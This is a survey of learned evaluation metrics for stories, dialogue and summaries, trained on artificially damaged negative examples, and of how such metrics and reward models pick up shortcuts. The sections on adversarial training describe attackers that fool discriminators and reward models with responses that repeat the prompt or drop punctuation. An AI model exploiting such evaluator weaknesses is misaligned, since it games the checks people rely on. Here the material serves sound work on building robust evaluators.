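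In Guan and Huang's example story, a man called Ken goes jogging. The morning is crisp and cool, he feels good and energetic, he decides to jog for longer than usual, and he goes several miles out of his way. The program damages this story with all four techniques. It changes the weather to "crisp and cool and cool" (repetition) and makes Ken feel "bad and energetic" (substitution). It also swaps the last two sentences (reordering) and changes the story so that Ken does not go the extra miles (altered negation).

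Not all of these changes do much harm. If the program had only swapped the last two sentences, Ken would have gone several miles out of his way and then decided to keep jogging for longer than normal. That story still makes sense, but it would have been labeled "bad". Guan and Huang suspect that such examples explain some of the low scores UNION gives to reasonable stories.

UNION is a BERT model with about 110 million parameters. Guan and Huang trained one version on about 88,000 stories from ROCStories and another on about 273,000 from WritingPrompts, adding an equal number of damaged copies to each set. They cut the WritingPrompts stories to about 200 words because generators at the time could rarely sustain a longer plot.

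The model has two tasks. One is to classify the story as human or damaged, using the cross-entropy loss. The other is to restore the original story by predicting the word that belongs in each position. For a story of n words, the restoring loss is

L(restore) = −(1/n) Σ log P(original word i | damaged story)

and the total loss is L(classify) + 0.1 × L(restore). A label only tells the model that something is wrong somewhere in about 50 words, whereas the restoring task also indicates where. Without it, UNION's Spearman correlation with human ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.40 on ROCStories and from 0.45 to 0.38 on WritingPrompts.

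UNION is poor at correcting text. Given a story in which the sentence "we had a great time" appeared twice, it replaced the second one with "we" and some full stops, so it found the fault but didn't produce a better sentence. One difficulty is that the model predicts words by position, so a single extra word near the beginning shifts the correct answer for every later position.

### Tests of UNION

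The test sets contained 400 machine-written stories for ROCStories and 200 for WritingPrompts. Seven annotators judged whether each story was reasonable, and the story's human score was the share who said it was. The table gives Spearman correlations with these scores.

| Metric | What it learned from | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNION | Human stories and damaged copies | 0.46 | 0.45 |
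| BLEURT | Synthetic sentence pairs, then a few hundred rated stories | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 perplexity (sign reversed) | Ordinary text | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| RUBER's unreferenced part, with BERT | Real and random continuations | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Human-or-machine classifier | Human stories and machine stories | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. It did badly on WritingPrompts, probably because the longer stories there contained more repetition, to which language models assign very high probability.

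UNION's lead over the human-or-machine classifier is much too large to be due to chance. The classifier probably failed because all 600 test stories were machine-written, by the same generators that had supplied its negative examples. It had learned to tell human text from machine text, so it could correctly label every story "machine" without separating the better stories from the worse ones. UNION was trained without any machine-written text, and its scores could vary with the faults in each story.

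The ROCStories test may not have been fully independent. Of its 400 stories, 19 counted as reasonable, which leaves 381, exactly the number in the error survey. If these are the same stories, as seems likely, Guan and Huang chose their four kinds of damage after studying the errors in their own test set. This probably didn't inflate the result by much, because the annotations weren't used in training and UNION did almost as well on WritingPrompts. A bigger limitation is that so few of the stories were reasonable, so the test mainly measures whether UNION can tell very bad stories from fairly bad ones.

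Guan and Huang also retrained UNION four times, leaving out one kind of damage each time. Without reordering, the Pearson correlation on the 400 stories fell from 0.37 to 0.23. Leaving out any of the other three lowered it by only 0.04 to 0.06. Reordering may have mattered most because conflicting logic was the most common fault in the survey. But reordering was also the most common kind of damage, so removing it changed the training data more than removing any other kind did.

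They also made four sets of stories, each combining the 19 reasonable stories with stories that had one type of error. Omitting repetition from the training data lowered the correlation on repetitive stories from 0.69 to 0.47. Omitting substitution lowered the correlation most on incoherent stories, and omitting reordering lowered it most on stories with conflicting logic. This pattern would be expected if each kind of damage teaches the metric about the fault it imitates. But the repetitive set had only 43 stories, and the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.69 runs from about 0.50 to 0.82. Because the same 19 reasonable stories appear in every set, a few unusual ones would affect every result.

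It is less clear that shuffled sentences taught UNION anything about logic. In OpenMEVA, Guan and colleagues took human stories and reversed a cause and its effect, two events in time, or the words that mark these relations, such as "before" and "after". On ROCStories, UNION's scores correlated with the presence of this damage at 0.14 for causal changes and 0.18 for temporal changes, compared with 0.55 for repeated phrases. On WritingPrompts, the correlations for causal and temporal changes were both about 0.05. Shuffling may instead have taught UNION to detect cruder signs of disorder, such as a pronoun that comes before the name it refers to.

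UNION also did worse when the training and test stories came from different collections. On ROCStories, its Spearman correlation was 0.46 when trained on the same collection and 0.25 when trained on WritingPrompts. On WritingPrompts, the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.29 when UNION was trained on ROCStories instead. None of the other trained metrics scored above 0.13 in this test, so training on damaged text seems to generalise better than the alternatives of the time. Still, a developer with a new kind of story would have to retrain UNION or accept a correlation roughly half to two thirds as high.

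Some of UNION's mistakes are easy for a person to spot. It gave a score of 1.00 to a story about a well-off lawyer who has never been to college, feels like a fraud and decides to major in philosophy, though only one of seven annotators found the story reasonable. It gave 0.00 to a story that six of the seven accepted, about a woman who burns herself on a coffee pot and becomes more careful. The lawyer story has no repeated phrases or misplaced sentences, but it defies common sense, and rules for moving and replacing words don't easily produce that kind of error.

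### Damaging the plot instead of the sentences

Ghazarian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation*, argued that UNION's negative examples are too unlike the bad stories that language models write. In their example, Jenny likes fresh fish, so she goes fishing, catches nothing all day and goes home disappointed. In UNION's damaged copy, a sentence about a man's workout program interrupts the story, and Jenny has to "unpack it up" before she goes home. No competent language model would write this, so a classifier can learn to detect such clumsy edits without learning much about plots.

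Their method, MANPLTS (short for "manipulated plots"), damages an outline of the story and has a language model write the story from it. The outline of a ROCStories text is a short list of keywords for each sentence. For the longer WritingPrompts stories it consists of verbs and the people and things involved in each action. Ghazarian and colleagues first trained BART, a language model from Facebook, to turn outlines into stories. For each negative example, a program then applied two to four of the following changes to an outline:

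- It puts events in the wrong order. A model called COMET predicts, for instance, that working leads to getting paid, and the program reverses the two.
- It inserts a contradictory concept from ConceptNet next to an existing one.
- It repeats parts of the outline in different places.
- It replaces parts of the outline with material from elsewhere.

BART links the odd elements into a story, so the sentences are grammatical but the events don't make sense together. This was a typical failure of language models at the time. In BART's version of the fishing story, Jenny has run out of fish and a friend offers to buy her some. She then brings worms and a chair, decides to play with them, lies down on the chair, gets wet and goes home disappointed.

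A second step, adversarial filtering, removes the easy examples. BART writes six bad stories for each human one. A classifier learns to separate good stories from bad on part of the data. In the rest, the program replaces bad stories that the classifier easily detects with ones that are harder to detect. After many rounds, the three bad stories that are hardest to detect remain for each human story.

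To compare kinds of damage fairly, Ghazarian and colleagues trained the same classifier on each set of negative examples. They used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for the short stories and Longformer, which can process longer texts, for WritingPrompts. Five people rated the plausibility of each test story from 0 to 5. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Negative examples | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
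|---|---|---|
| Half of the sentences replaced at random | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 15% of the keywords replaced with antonyms | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| UNION's mixture of damage | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Damaged plots | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Damaged plots after adversarial filtering | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Ghazarian and colleagues retrained UNION on the same stories, and it scored only 0.22 and 0.19. RoBERTa and Longformer scored more than twice as high when trained on stories damaged in UNION's way, so much of the gap between UNION and the best MANPLTS metric comes from the newer classifiers.

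The 0.74 also needs a large discount, because half of the 300 test stories in each collection were human and the other half came from GPT-2. MANPLTS trains on human stories as good and BART's stories as bad, so its classifier can learn to recognise machine writing as well as bad plots. Suppose that a metric knew only who had written each story, and that people rated the human stories d standard deviations higher on average, measured within each group. Its Pearson correlation with the ratings would be

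r = d / √(d² + 4)

A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.45, and a gap of two gives 0.71. The metric could reach these figures even if it couldn't rank two human stories or two machine stories against each other. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that the WritingPrompts results were high because both people and metrics could easily recognise long machine stories. UNION's damaged stories contain no machine text, so the classifiers trained on them had less chance to benefit from this.

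The MANPLTS classifier trained on ROCStories did better on WritingPrompts (0.57) than on ROCStories itself (0.50), which is another sign that the WritingPrompts test was easy. The comparison on short stories is probably more informative, and there the advantage of damaged plots over UNION's damage was 0.04, or 0.10 with filtering. So writing the errors out naturally seems to help, but by less than the headline figures suggest. In both this test and UNION's, people judged whether a story made sense, not whether they would enjoy reading it.

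### Altered facts in summaries

This method suits summaries better than stories because a summary can be checked against its source document. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced FactCC, a classifier that predicts whether an article supports a given sentence of its summary.

A program made the training data from CNN and Daily Mail news articles, without any human labels. It used sentences from an article as positive examples, because the article supports them, and made more by translating such sentences into another language and back. To make negative examples, it swapped a name or number for another from the same article, exchanged one pronoun for another, or added or removed a negation. For example, it might change the amount of a legal claim from $12.6 million to $3.45 million. The program also duplicated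 or deleted random words in both positive and negative examples, so that untidy text alone would not indicate a false claim. This produced about a million examples.

To test FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues labelled 503 sentences from the output of ten summarisation systems themselves, because crowdworkers had disagreed too often. FactCC's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, was 74%. Guessing would give 50%. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading because most of the sentences were correct, so a classifier that approved everything would have scored well. The same BERT model reached a balanced accuracy of only about 52% when trained on large human-labelled datasets for related tasks, which suggests that having the right kinds of errors in the training data mattered more than having human labels.

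But 74% accuracy on real errors was far below what such classifiers achieved on artificial ones. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained several classifiers on the kind of damage used to train FactCC. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate on new examples of the same damage, but 72% to 77% accurate on the real errors in Kryściński and colleagues' test set. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, they were 51% to 54% accurate, hardly better than guessing.

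The XSum result fairly clearly reflects a mismatch between FactCC's artificial errors and the real ones in XSum summaries. Goyal and Durrett found that 60% of the errors in their sample of XSum summaries introduced information that was not in the article. FactCC's swaps take replacements from the article, so a classifier trained on them sees hardly any invented facts. When Goyal and Durrett trained the same type of classifier on 2,000 real summaries with human labels, its accuracy on XSum rose to 66%. A more detailed classifier, which checked each grammatical link between words, reached 79%. Yet the best classifier trained on those labels was only 56% accurate on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so training on real errors from one kind of summary didn't help much with another either.

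### The evaluators in use now

Researchers still train fact-checkers on artificial errors, but now use language models to produce them. In *MiniCheck* (2024), GPT-3.5 splits a claim into simple facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then turns all the sentences into a document. To make a negative example, it rewrites the document without one of the sentences, so the claim loses part of its support. Because the same claim appears in both positive and negative examples, the classifier can't rely on odd wording in the claim and has to compare it with the document. Trained on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing dataset, a model with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost.

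The same work introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that now has 11 sets of human-labelled claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists FactCC among the earlier checkers. In November 2026 the top five systems on the benchmark's leaderboard were "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. The best of them had an average balanced accuracy of 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson's commercial system, which combines the answers of three models, scored about the same, at 79.51%. These figures can't be compared directly with FactCC's 74%, which came from a different and much narrower test. The task is far from solved, since all the leading systems score about 60% on ExpertQA, one of the 11 sets.

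LLM judges can also do the checking. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) has a judge split each summary into simple facts and check them against the conversation. The summary's score is the share of facts that are supported. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), models list and describe every inconsistency they find, which is more useful to an editor than a single score. The main argument for small trained checkers is that they cost less. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, running the benchmark could cost as much as $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model.

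For stories and dialogue, LLM judges and reward models have largely replaced metrics such as RUBER, UNION and MANPLTS. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the original purpose of LLM judges as replacing human annotation, and they need no negative examples. At an intermediate stage, researchers used damaged text during scoring rather than training. *DeltaScore* (2023) damages the story under evaluation and measures how far its probability under a language model falls, on the theory that the fall is larger for a good story. It agreed with human ratings better than the other metrics in its comparison on every aspect rated.

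Deliberate damage can also test the new evaluators. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) adds more and more factual errors to correct answers and checks whether an evaluator's score falls accordingly. LLM judges were less reliable on this test than methods that split an answer into separate statements and check each one.

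## What makes a negative example useful or misleading?

A classifier learns whatever separates its good examples from its bad ones, whether or not readers care about it. The ideal negative example therefore matches good text except for a fault that readers mind and that current language models still make. A negative example can fall short of this because it is too easy to detect, because it is actually fine, or because its errors are ones that current models no longer make.

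### Negatives that are too easy

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained small reward models to score image captions, using captions from the web as the chosen texts. When the rejected text was the caption of another image, the reward model got 99% of its training comparisons right. But it did worse on a public benchmark than the same model without this training, because it had learned a shortcut based on length and style. When the rejected captions instead came from a language model describing the same image, the reward model was right on only 36% of the benchmark's pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and it tended to give higher scores to captions with more invented content. Human and machine captions differ in length and style as well as accuracy, and the reward model learned all of these differences.

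Stories contain similar cues. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares professional short fiction with language models' continuations and finds the human text less predictable for every model and collection tested. A classifier could therefore often tell the two apart by predictability alone. Less predictable stories also tended to get higher quality scores, so the cue has some value, but readers probably wouldn't accept unpredictability as a definition of good writing.

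An invented case with length as the cue shows why training doesn't fix the problem. Suppose that the good stories in a training set are 55 or 60 words long and consistent. The bad ones contradict themselves, and they are only 40 or 45 words long because the damage also removed some text. A classifier could ignore the contradictions and use only the number of words, n:

D = 1 / (1 + e^−(n − 50))

| Story | Words | Score |
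|---|---|---|
| Training, consistent | 60 | 0.99995 |
| Training, consistent | 55 | 0.993 |
| Training, contradictory | 45 | 0.007 |
| Training, contradictory | 40 | 0.00005 |
| Test, consistent | 52 | 0.88 |
| Test, contradictory | 52 | 0.88 |
| Test, consistent | 48 | 0.12 |
| Test, contradictory | 54 | 0.98 |

With equal numbers of each training story, the accuracy is 100% and the average cross-entropy loss is about 0.003. But two new 52-word stories get the same score, so the metric can't show which is better. If the contradictory story is slightly longer, the metric rates it as better with high confidence.

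More training on the same data would barely help. Under cross-entropy loss, each story affects the classifier in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. That gap is 0.5 for a classifier that hasn't learned anything. Here it has shrunk to an average of 0.003, so the training signal for detecting contradictions is about 150 times weaker than at the start. Real networks learn several cues at once, but tend to learn the easy ones first.

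Matching the lengths of good and bad texts can help, but matching them overall isn't enough. Suppose that good mysteries have 60 words and good romances 40, while bad mysteries have 40 and bad romances 60. Half the good texts and half the bad ones are then long, but genre and length together still reveal every label. Li and colleagues show that length drops out of the ideal score only if good and bad texts with the same content have the same distribution of lengths. In their data, the edited caption was about 5% shorter in a third of the pairs. Length still affected the scores, in opposite directions for two sizes of the model.

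### Negatives that are acceptable text

Harder negatives carry the opposite risk, because they may have nothing wrong with them. The jogging story with its last two sentences swapped was one such case in UNION's training method. A good language model that fills gaps in human dialogues will produce many more, since its version may be as good as the original.

Lu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Open-Domain Text Evaluation via Contrastive Distribution Methods* (2024). They removed parts of human dialogues, had the language model T5 fill the gaps, and trained a metric to treat the results as bad. As larger versions of T5 produced better fillings, the metric's Spearman correlation with human ratings of coherence fell from 0.31 with the small version to 0.19 with the medium-sized one and 0.09 with the large one.

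Wrong labels need not do this much damage. Suppose that a share f of the negatives is really a random sample of good text. The ideal score becomes

D = p(x) / ((1 + f) p(x) + (1 − f) q(x))

This still rises with the ratio of p to q, so the texts stay in the same order. The only change is that the scores are compressed below 1/(1 + f), which is 0.83 when f is 20%. But T5's fillings differ from a random sample of good text because they contain patterns typical of a language model, and the classifier probably learned to treat those patterns as faults. Consistent labelling mistakes are therefore more worrying than random ones.

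Developers of search engines face the same difficulty. They train the engines on passages that nearly answer a query, but looking for such passages also turns up correct answers that nobody has labelled. According to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), filtering out the suspected correct answers raised one system's score on a standard question set from 81.9 to 84.1. The filter can be a slower, more accurate model, though it's much less clear what such a model should check in stories.

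### Errors that generators no longer make

Guan and Huang designed UNION's damage after studying stories by GPT-2 and its contemporaries. Few current models would write that the weather was "crisp and cool and cool". In *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024), three experts checked 100 dialogues by GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and found no fluency errors. The problems they did find were in coherence and common sense. LLM judges were bad at finding these problems, and their correlations with the experts' coherence labels were between 0.12 and 0.27.

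The errors in long stories are even subtler. *Lost in Stories* (2026) sorts them into 19 types, including forgotten abilities, abandoned plot elements and characters whose appearance changes. If a character can swim in one chapter but can't in a later one, both passages may be well written. Negative examples made by repeating a phrase or shuffling neighbouring sentences don't imitate this kind of error.

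Old test sets can hide the problem, because a metric trained on old errors will do well on the output of old systems. FED, one of the two dialogue collections Lu and colleagues used for testing, contains replies by chatbots that *Soda-Eval* (2024) calls "arguably obsolete". Prompted language models had already overtaken this kind of metric. In *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation* (2023), ChatGPT did far better than classifiers trained on artificial negatives.

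### UNION on unfamiliar stories and controlled edits

OpenMEVA offers the most detailed check on a metric trained with constructed negatives, in this case UNION. The check isn't fully independent, since UNION's two creators also worked on the benchmark, but Guan and colleagues collected new machine stories and new ratings for it. UNION did worse when it was trained on one story collection and tested on the other, as it had in Guan and Huang's earlier tests. Its Pearson correlation with the new ratings fell from 0.41 to 0.21 on ROCStories and from 0.33 to 0.23 on WritingPrompts.

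The correlation for GPT-2's perplexity, which needs no negative examples, fell much less. After fine-tuning on the other collection, it was 0.25 on ROCStories and 0.24 on WritingPrompts. These small leads over UNION are within the margin of error, but UNION no longer had the advantage it had gained from its negative examples.

Guan and colleagues also edited stories to see which changes affected the scores. The table gives the correlation between UNION's score and whether a story was unedited. The correlation should be high for harmful edits and close to zero for harmless ones.

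| Edit | Harmful? | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sentence in different words | Yes | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Swap a thing for a related one, such as Halloween for Christmas | Yes | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Bring in unrelated words or sentences | Yes | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Use antonyms, or add or remove negations | Yes | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Replace words with synonyms | No | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Misspell fewer than 2% of the words | Hardly | 0.60 | 0.38 |

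On ROCStories, a few typing errors lowered UNION's scores more than any real fault did. When the intact and edited groups are the same size, a correlation of r means that their average scores differ by 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations. The typing errors therefore lowered the average score by about 1.5 standard deviations, but reversing causes and effects lowered it by only 0.3. UNION seems to have learned to use a surface cue, treating odd-looking text as bad.

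The correlation of 0.17 for negations and antonyms is surprising because altered negation is one of the four kinds of damage used to make UNION's negative examples. The figure is a little low partly because the test had eight times as many edited stories as intact ones, which reduces the correlation. Even after correcting for this imbalance, the average scores of intact and edited stories differ by only about half a standard deviation.

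### Filling gaps with a weakened model

Lu and colleagues responded to the problem of acceptable negatives by making the gap-filling model worse on purpose. Their contrastive distribution methods use a small and a large language model from the same family, on the assumption that the large one is better. The weakened model chooses each filling with a probability proportional to

p(small) × (p(small) / p(large))^γ

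where p(small) and p(large) are the probabilities that the two models give it, and γ controls the amount of weakening. For example, the small model might complete "She stirred her tea with a" with "spoon" 40% of the time and "fork" 10% of the time, while the large model's figures are 80% and 2%. With γ set to 1, the formula gives 0.20 for "spoon" and 0.50 for "fork", so the weakened model writes "fork" two and a half times as often. The sentence remains grammatical but contains a mistake that the larger model has learned to avoid.

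Contrasting small T5, the weak model, with an 11-billion-parameter version, the strong one, raised the metric's correlation with coherence ratings on FED from 0.31 for small T5 alone to 0.53. On DSTC9, a collection of 2,200 dialogues, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The lead over DEAM (0.47 on FED and 0.19 on DSTC9), an earlier metric that damages a formal representation of a dialogue's meaning, was much smaller. FED has only 125 dialogues, so the 95% interval around 0.53 runs from about 0.39 to 0.65 and includes DEAM's score. The best version also used DEAM's method of choosing where to make the gaps. In a similar setup, one short gap in a random place gave a correlation of only 0.12.

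The weak model has to be very weak. Replacing small T5 with the medium-sized version lowered the correlation on FED to about 0.3, and using a pair of much larger Llama 2 models gave only 0.18. These results come from tests on old chatbots, so the method may mainly train a metric to recognize the mistakes of small models. Lu and colleagues got their best results, 0.59 and 0.28, by scoring dialogues directly from the difference between the two models' probabilities, without using the models to generate negatives.

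### Training an attacker

Another way to find useful negatives is to search for bad text that the current metric likes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, began with a discriminator trained to separate human replies on Reddit from those of the chatbot DialoGPT. They then alternated between two steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker, which starts as a copy of the chatbot, to write replies that the discriminator scores highly.
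2. The discriminator trains on human replies paired with the attacker's, until it can tell them apart again.

This resembles the adversarial networks of Goodfellow and colleagues, with two changes. Each new attacker starts from the original chatbot, because an attacker that has learned to write gibberish rarely recovers. The discriminator also keeps training on the replies of all earlier attackers so that it doesn't forget them. Attackers still tended to find one trick that worked in any conversation, so Gao and colleagues combined the discriminator's score with that of a second classifier, which detects replies that don't fit the context.

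Early attackers could fool the discriminator with nonsense. In round 5, one answered "Why does anything exist?" with mock-biblical text that began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother". By round 40, the answer read more like a muddled Reddit comment. After about 30 rounds, the discriminator's accuracy stayed above 75% against every attacker up to that point. The table compares this discriminator with its version before this training and with one from ordinary adversarial training.

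| Source of the machine replies | Before | Ordinary adversarial training | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, most likely wording | 81% | 54% | 88% |
| DialoGPT, random sampling | 46% | 48% | 70% |
| Most successful attacker | 52% | 41% | 85% |
| GPT-3, most likely wording | 70% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-3, random sampling | 46% | 59% | 63% |

The GPT-3 results are the most informative because none of the discriminators had trained on its replies. But all of these figures measure how well a discriminator distinguishes human replies from machine-generated ones. Gao and colleagues did not compare the discriminators' scores with human ratings, and some of GPT-3's replies may have been good. Learning to reject good machine-generated replies improves a discriminator's detection accuracy but makes its scores a worse measure of quality.

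*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a safeguard against this. Its attacker looks for responses that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. The attacks showed that one leading reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, and another to responses without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the target, so most of these negatives were in fact bad.

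For retraining, Bukharin and colleagues paired each attack with an ordinary response as the chosen text. After two rounds, each adding about 1,000 such pairs, the attacks stopped working. A language model trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The improvement barely showed on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, where accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding more attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

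### Small edits and real mistakes

A simpler way to remove surface cues is to change one fact and leave the rest of the text alone. In the caption experiments, for example, Li and colleagues changed a red fence to a blue one, which kept the author, style and length the same. Training on such edits scored 3 to 5 points higher than training on the same number of pairs from a curated preference set, at least when only a small final layer was trained.

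Which facts the edits changed also mattered. Li and colleagues split the edits by whether a separate image-recognition model could detect the change, then trained a reward model on each half. The two had similar accuracy on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. A third reward model learned from a captioning model's own mistakes, found by automatic checks. Using it to select captions reduced hallucinations by 5.1 points, although it scored lower than its predecessor on every benchmark. This is good evidence for taking negatives from the generator that the metric will judge. It also suggests that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to which negatives to use.

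Researchers who train reward models for mathematical reasoning have also turned to real mistakes. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses a model's own wrong answers, and makes small edits, such as reversing a sign, when a problem is too easy for the model to get wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) takes a later step from a solution and presents it as a wrong next step, which expanded about 26,000 training pairs to roughly 220,000. The misplaced step has the right style and topic, but if it doesn't depend on the steps in between, it may be a valid next step mislabeled as wrong.

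*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, builds its negative examples from natural errors, rule-based damage and small edits to the best responses, so that length and formatting don't reveal which response is better. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing pairs and reduces the influence of any pair whose ranking is sensitive to rewording that preserves the meaning.

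### Pairs built from human stories

Stories have no correct answer to check against, so training pairs rest on assumptions about which version is better. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) first used human stories as the chosen texts and model stories as the rejected ones. Training converged quickly, but the reward model picked the best of four stories less than 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers suspect it relied on superficial differences in language.

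They replaced these pairs with three other kinds. In about 30,000 pairs, the chosen text is a human story and the rejected one is the same story with a limited part, such as the ending, rewritten by a model. In about 10,000, models wrote both stories, but only the writer of the chosen one had access to the human version. Both texts then have a model's style, so style alone can't identify the better one. Another 6,000 pairs consist of two human stories on similar themes, and the chosen one is the more widely read. Roughly half of the final 100,000 pairs involve no human writing. They compare two model stories, and the better one is decided by another model's verdict or by the size of the generator.

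Several rewriting prompts tell the model to improve the text, for example by making the prose more "evocative, poetic, and rhythmical", so the "rejected" label is correct only if the model fails. Xia and colleagues say the guided model is given the human continuation, but in their example prompt it gets the title and beginning of the story, while the other model gets only the title. The guided story may be better simply because that model was given more of the original.

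Xia and colleagues checked the assumption behind the rewrites on 20 samples, and the assumption behind the guided stories on another 20. Even if all 20 rewrites had been worse than the originals, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), or about 4,200 wrong labels among the 30,000 rewriting pairs. If the model's rewrites improve on the originals mostly in one respect, such as vivid description, these errors would be systematic, and the reward model would learn to penalise vivid description.

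The constructed pairs seem to help. Xia and colleagues replaced each kind in turn with pairs in which a larger model's story counts as better than a smaller model's. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points without the rewrites, 2.2 without the guided stories and 1.1 without the pairs of human stories. But there are far more rewrites than pairs of either other kind, and the loss per thousand pairs is about 0.2 points for all three. The 1.1-point loss also amounts to only a dozen of the 1,133 test items.

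## Does a metric that detects incoherence predict which text readers like?

A story can be coherent and still be dull, so testing UNION and MANPLTS on coherence doesn't show whether such metrics can predict what readers like. For StoryER, Chen and colleagues trained a metric on readers' votes and compared it with the older metrics on both coherence and preference. UNION and MANPLTS could barely tell popular human stories from unpopular ones, while the metric trained on votes was poor at detecting incoherence.

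### Votes, ratings and comments

The stories come from the WritingPrompts forum, where amateur writers reply to prompts. Readers vote each story up or down, and the score indicates its popularity, as *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) explains. Chen and colleagues collected 193,842 stories posted before March 2020. They dropped stories from the last few months because these had had little time to gather votes, and kept only those of 200 to 800 words.

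The dataset has 116,971 pairs drawn from 63,929 stories. Each pair matches a popular story (at least 50 upvotes) with an unpopular one (zero or fewer) written for the same prompt. The test set has 22,887 of the pairs, and none of its prompts appear in the training data. Stories on fantastic themes tend to get more upvotes, so pairing stories within a prompt removes that easy cue.

Votes don't show why readers liked a story, so Chen and colleagues also gathered opinions on ten aspects of the writing, such as the ending, the characters and how frightening the story is. They found the aspects by analyzing the forum's comments with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. Crowdworkers then rated 5,964 stories from 1 to 5 on three to five aspects each and explained every rating. This gave 28,099 rated comments. Two classifiers added another 17,849 by sorting and rating existing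 comments from the forum.

StoryER is a Longformer model that outputs a preference score, a rating for each aspect and written comments. Only the preference score serves as the metric. The model learns it from the vote pairs through the margin ranking loss, with a margin of 0.3. The aspect ratings and comments have their own losses, which are added to the ranking loss. Most of StoryER's accuracy comes from the votes, since training on them alone gave 71.1% on the test pairs. Adding only the ratings raised this to 72.0%, adding only the comments raised it to 72.2%, and adding both raised it to 73.9%.

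The older metrics did much worse on the same pairs:

| Metric | What it learned from | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RUBER's unreferenced part, with BERT | Real and random continuations | 39.2% |
| UNION | Human stories and damaged copies | 48.7% |
| MANPLTS | Human stories and stories with damaged plots | 53.1% |
| Perplexity | Ordinary text | 61.8% |
| StoryER | Votes, aspect ratings and comments | 73.9% |

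Each popular story appears in about six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. But even if each of the 2,280 test prompts counted as a single observation, the margin of error would be only about two points either way. StoryER's lead is too large to be explained by sampling error, and UNION did no better than guessing.

UNION and MANPLTS were unlikely to do well on this test, because they were trained to give every human-written story a high score regardless of what readers thought of it, and both stories in each pair are human-written. More surprisingly, RUBER scored the unpopular story higher in 61% of pairs. It measures how well a text fits its prompt, so perhaps readers prefer stories that develop the prompt in unexpected ways.

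### Coherence and enjoyment in the same experiment

Chen and colleagues also compared the metrics with direct ratings of four sets of 200 stories. The forum set has 100 popular and 100 unpopular stories from WritingPrompts, each rated by eight people. They built a second set the same way from r/shortscarystories, a Reddit forum for horror.

The third set contains stories written by two language models, half by one trained on popular stories and half by one trained on unpopular stories. Annotators rated how much they enjoyed each story. Chen and colleagues kept only stories that the annotators had mistaken for human writing, reasoning that these had no serious coherence problems.

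The fourth set tests coherence and comes from the ratings that Ghazarian and colleagues collected for MANPLTS. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The last row shows a version of StoryER that was also trained on damaged stories.

| Metric | Forum stories, preference | Scary stories, preference | Machine stories, preference | MANPLTS test stories, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
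| UNION | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| MANPLTS | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.18 | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.70 |
| StoryER | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| StoryER with damaged stories | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

MANPLTS was far better than StoryER at judging coherence, but StoryER was better at judging preference. The contrast is clearest on human-written stories. On machine-generated stories, the 95% intervals overlap, at about 0.03 to 0.30 for MANPLTS and 0.21 to 0.46 for StoryER.

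Each of the two metrics had an advantage on the data its own creators had collected, and did best there. Part of the 0.73 for MANPLTS may again reflect an ability to recognise machine writing. Chen and colleagues describe the fourth set as machine-generated, but it may include some of the human stories from Ghazarian and colleagues' tests. UNION is supposed to detect incoherence, yet it did no better on this set than StoryER, which had never trained on incoherent stories.

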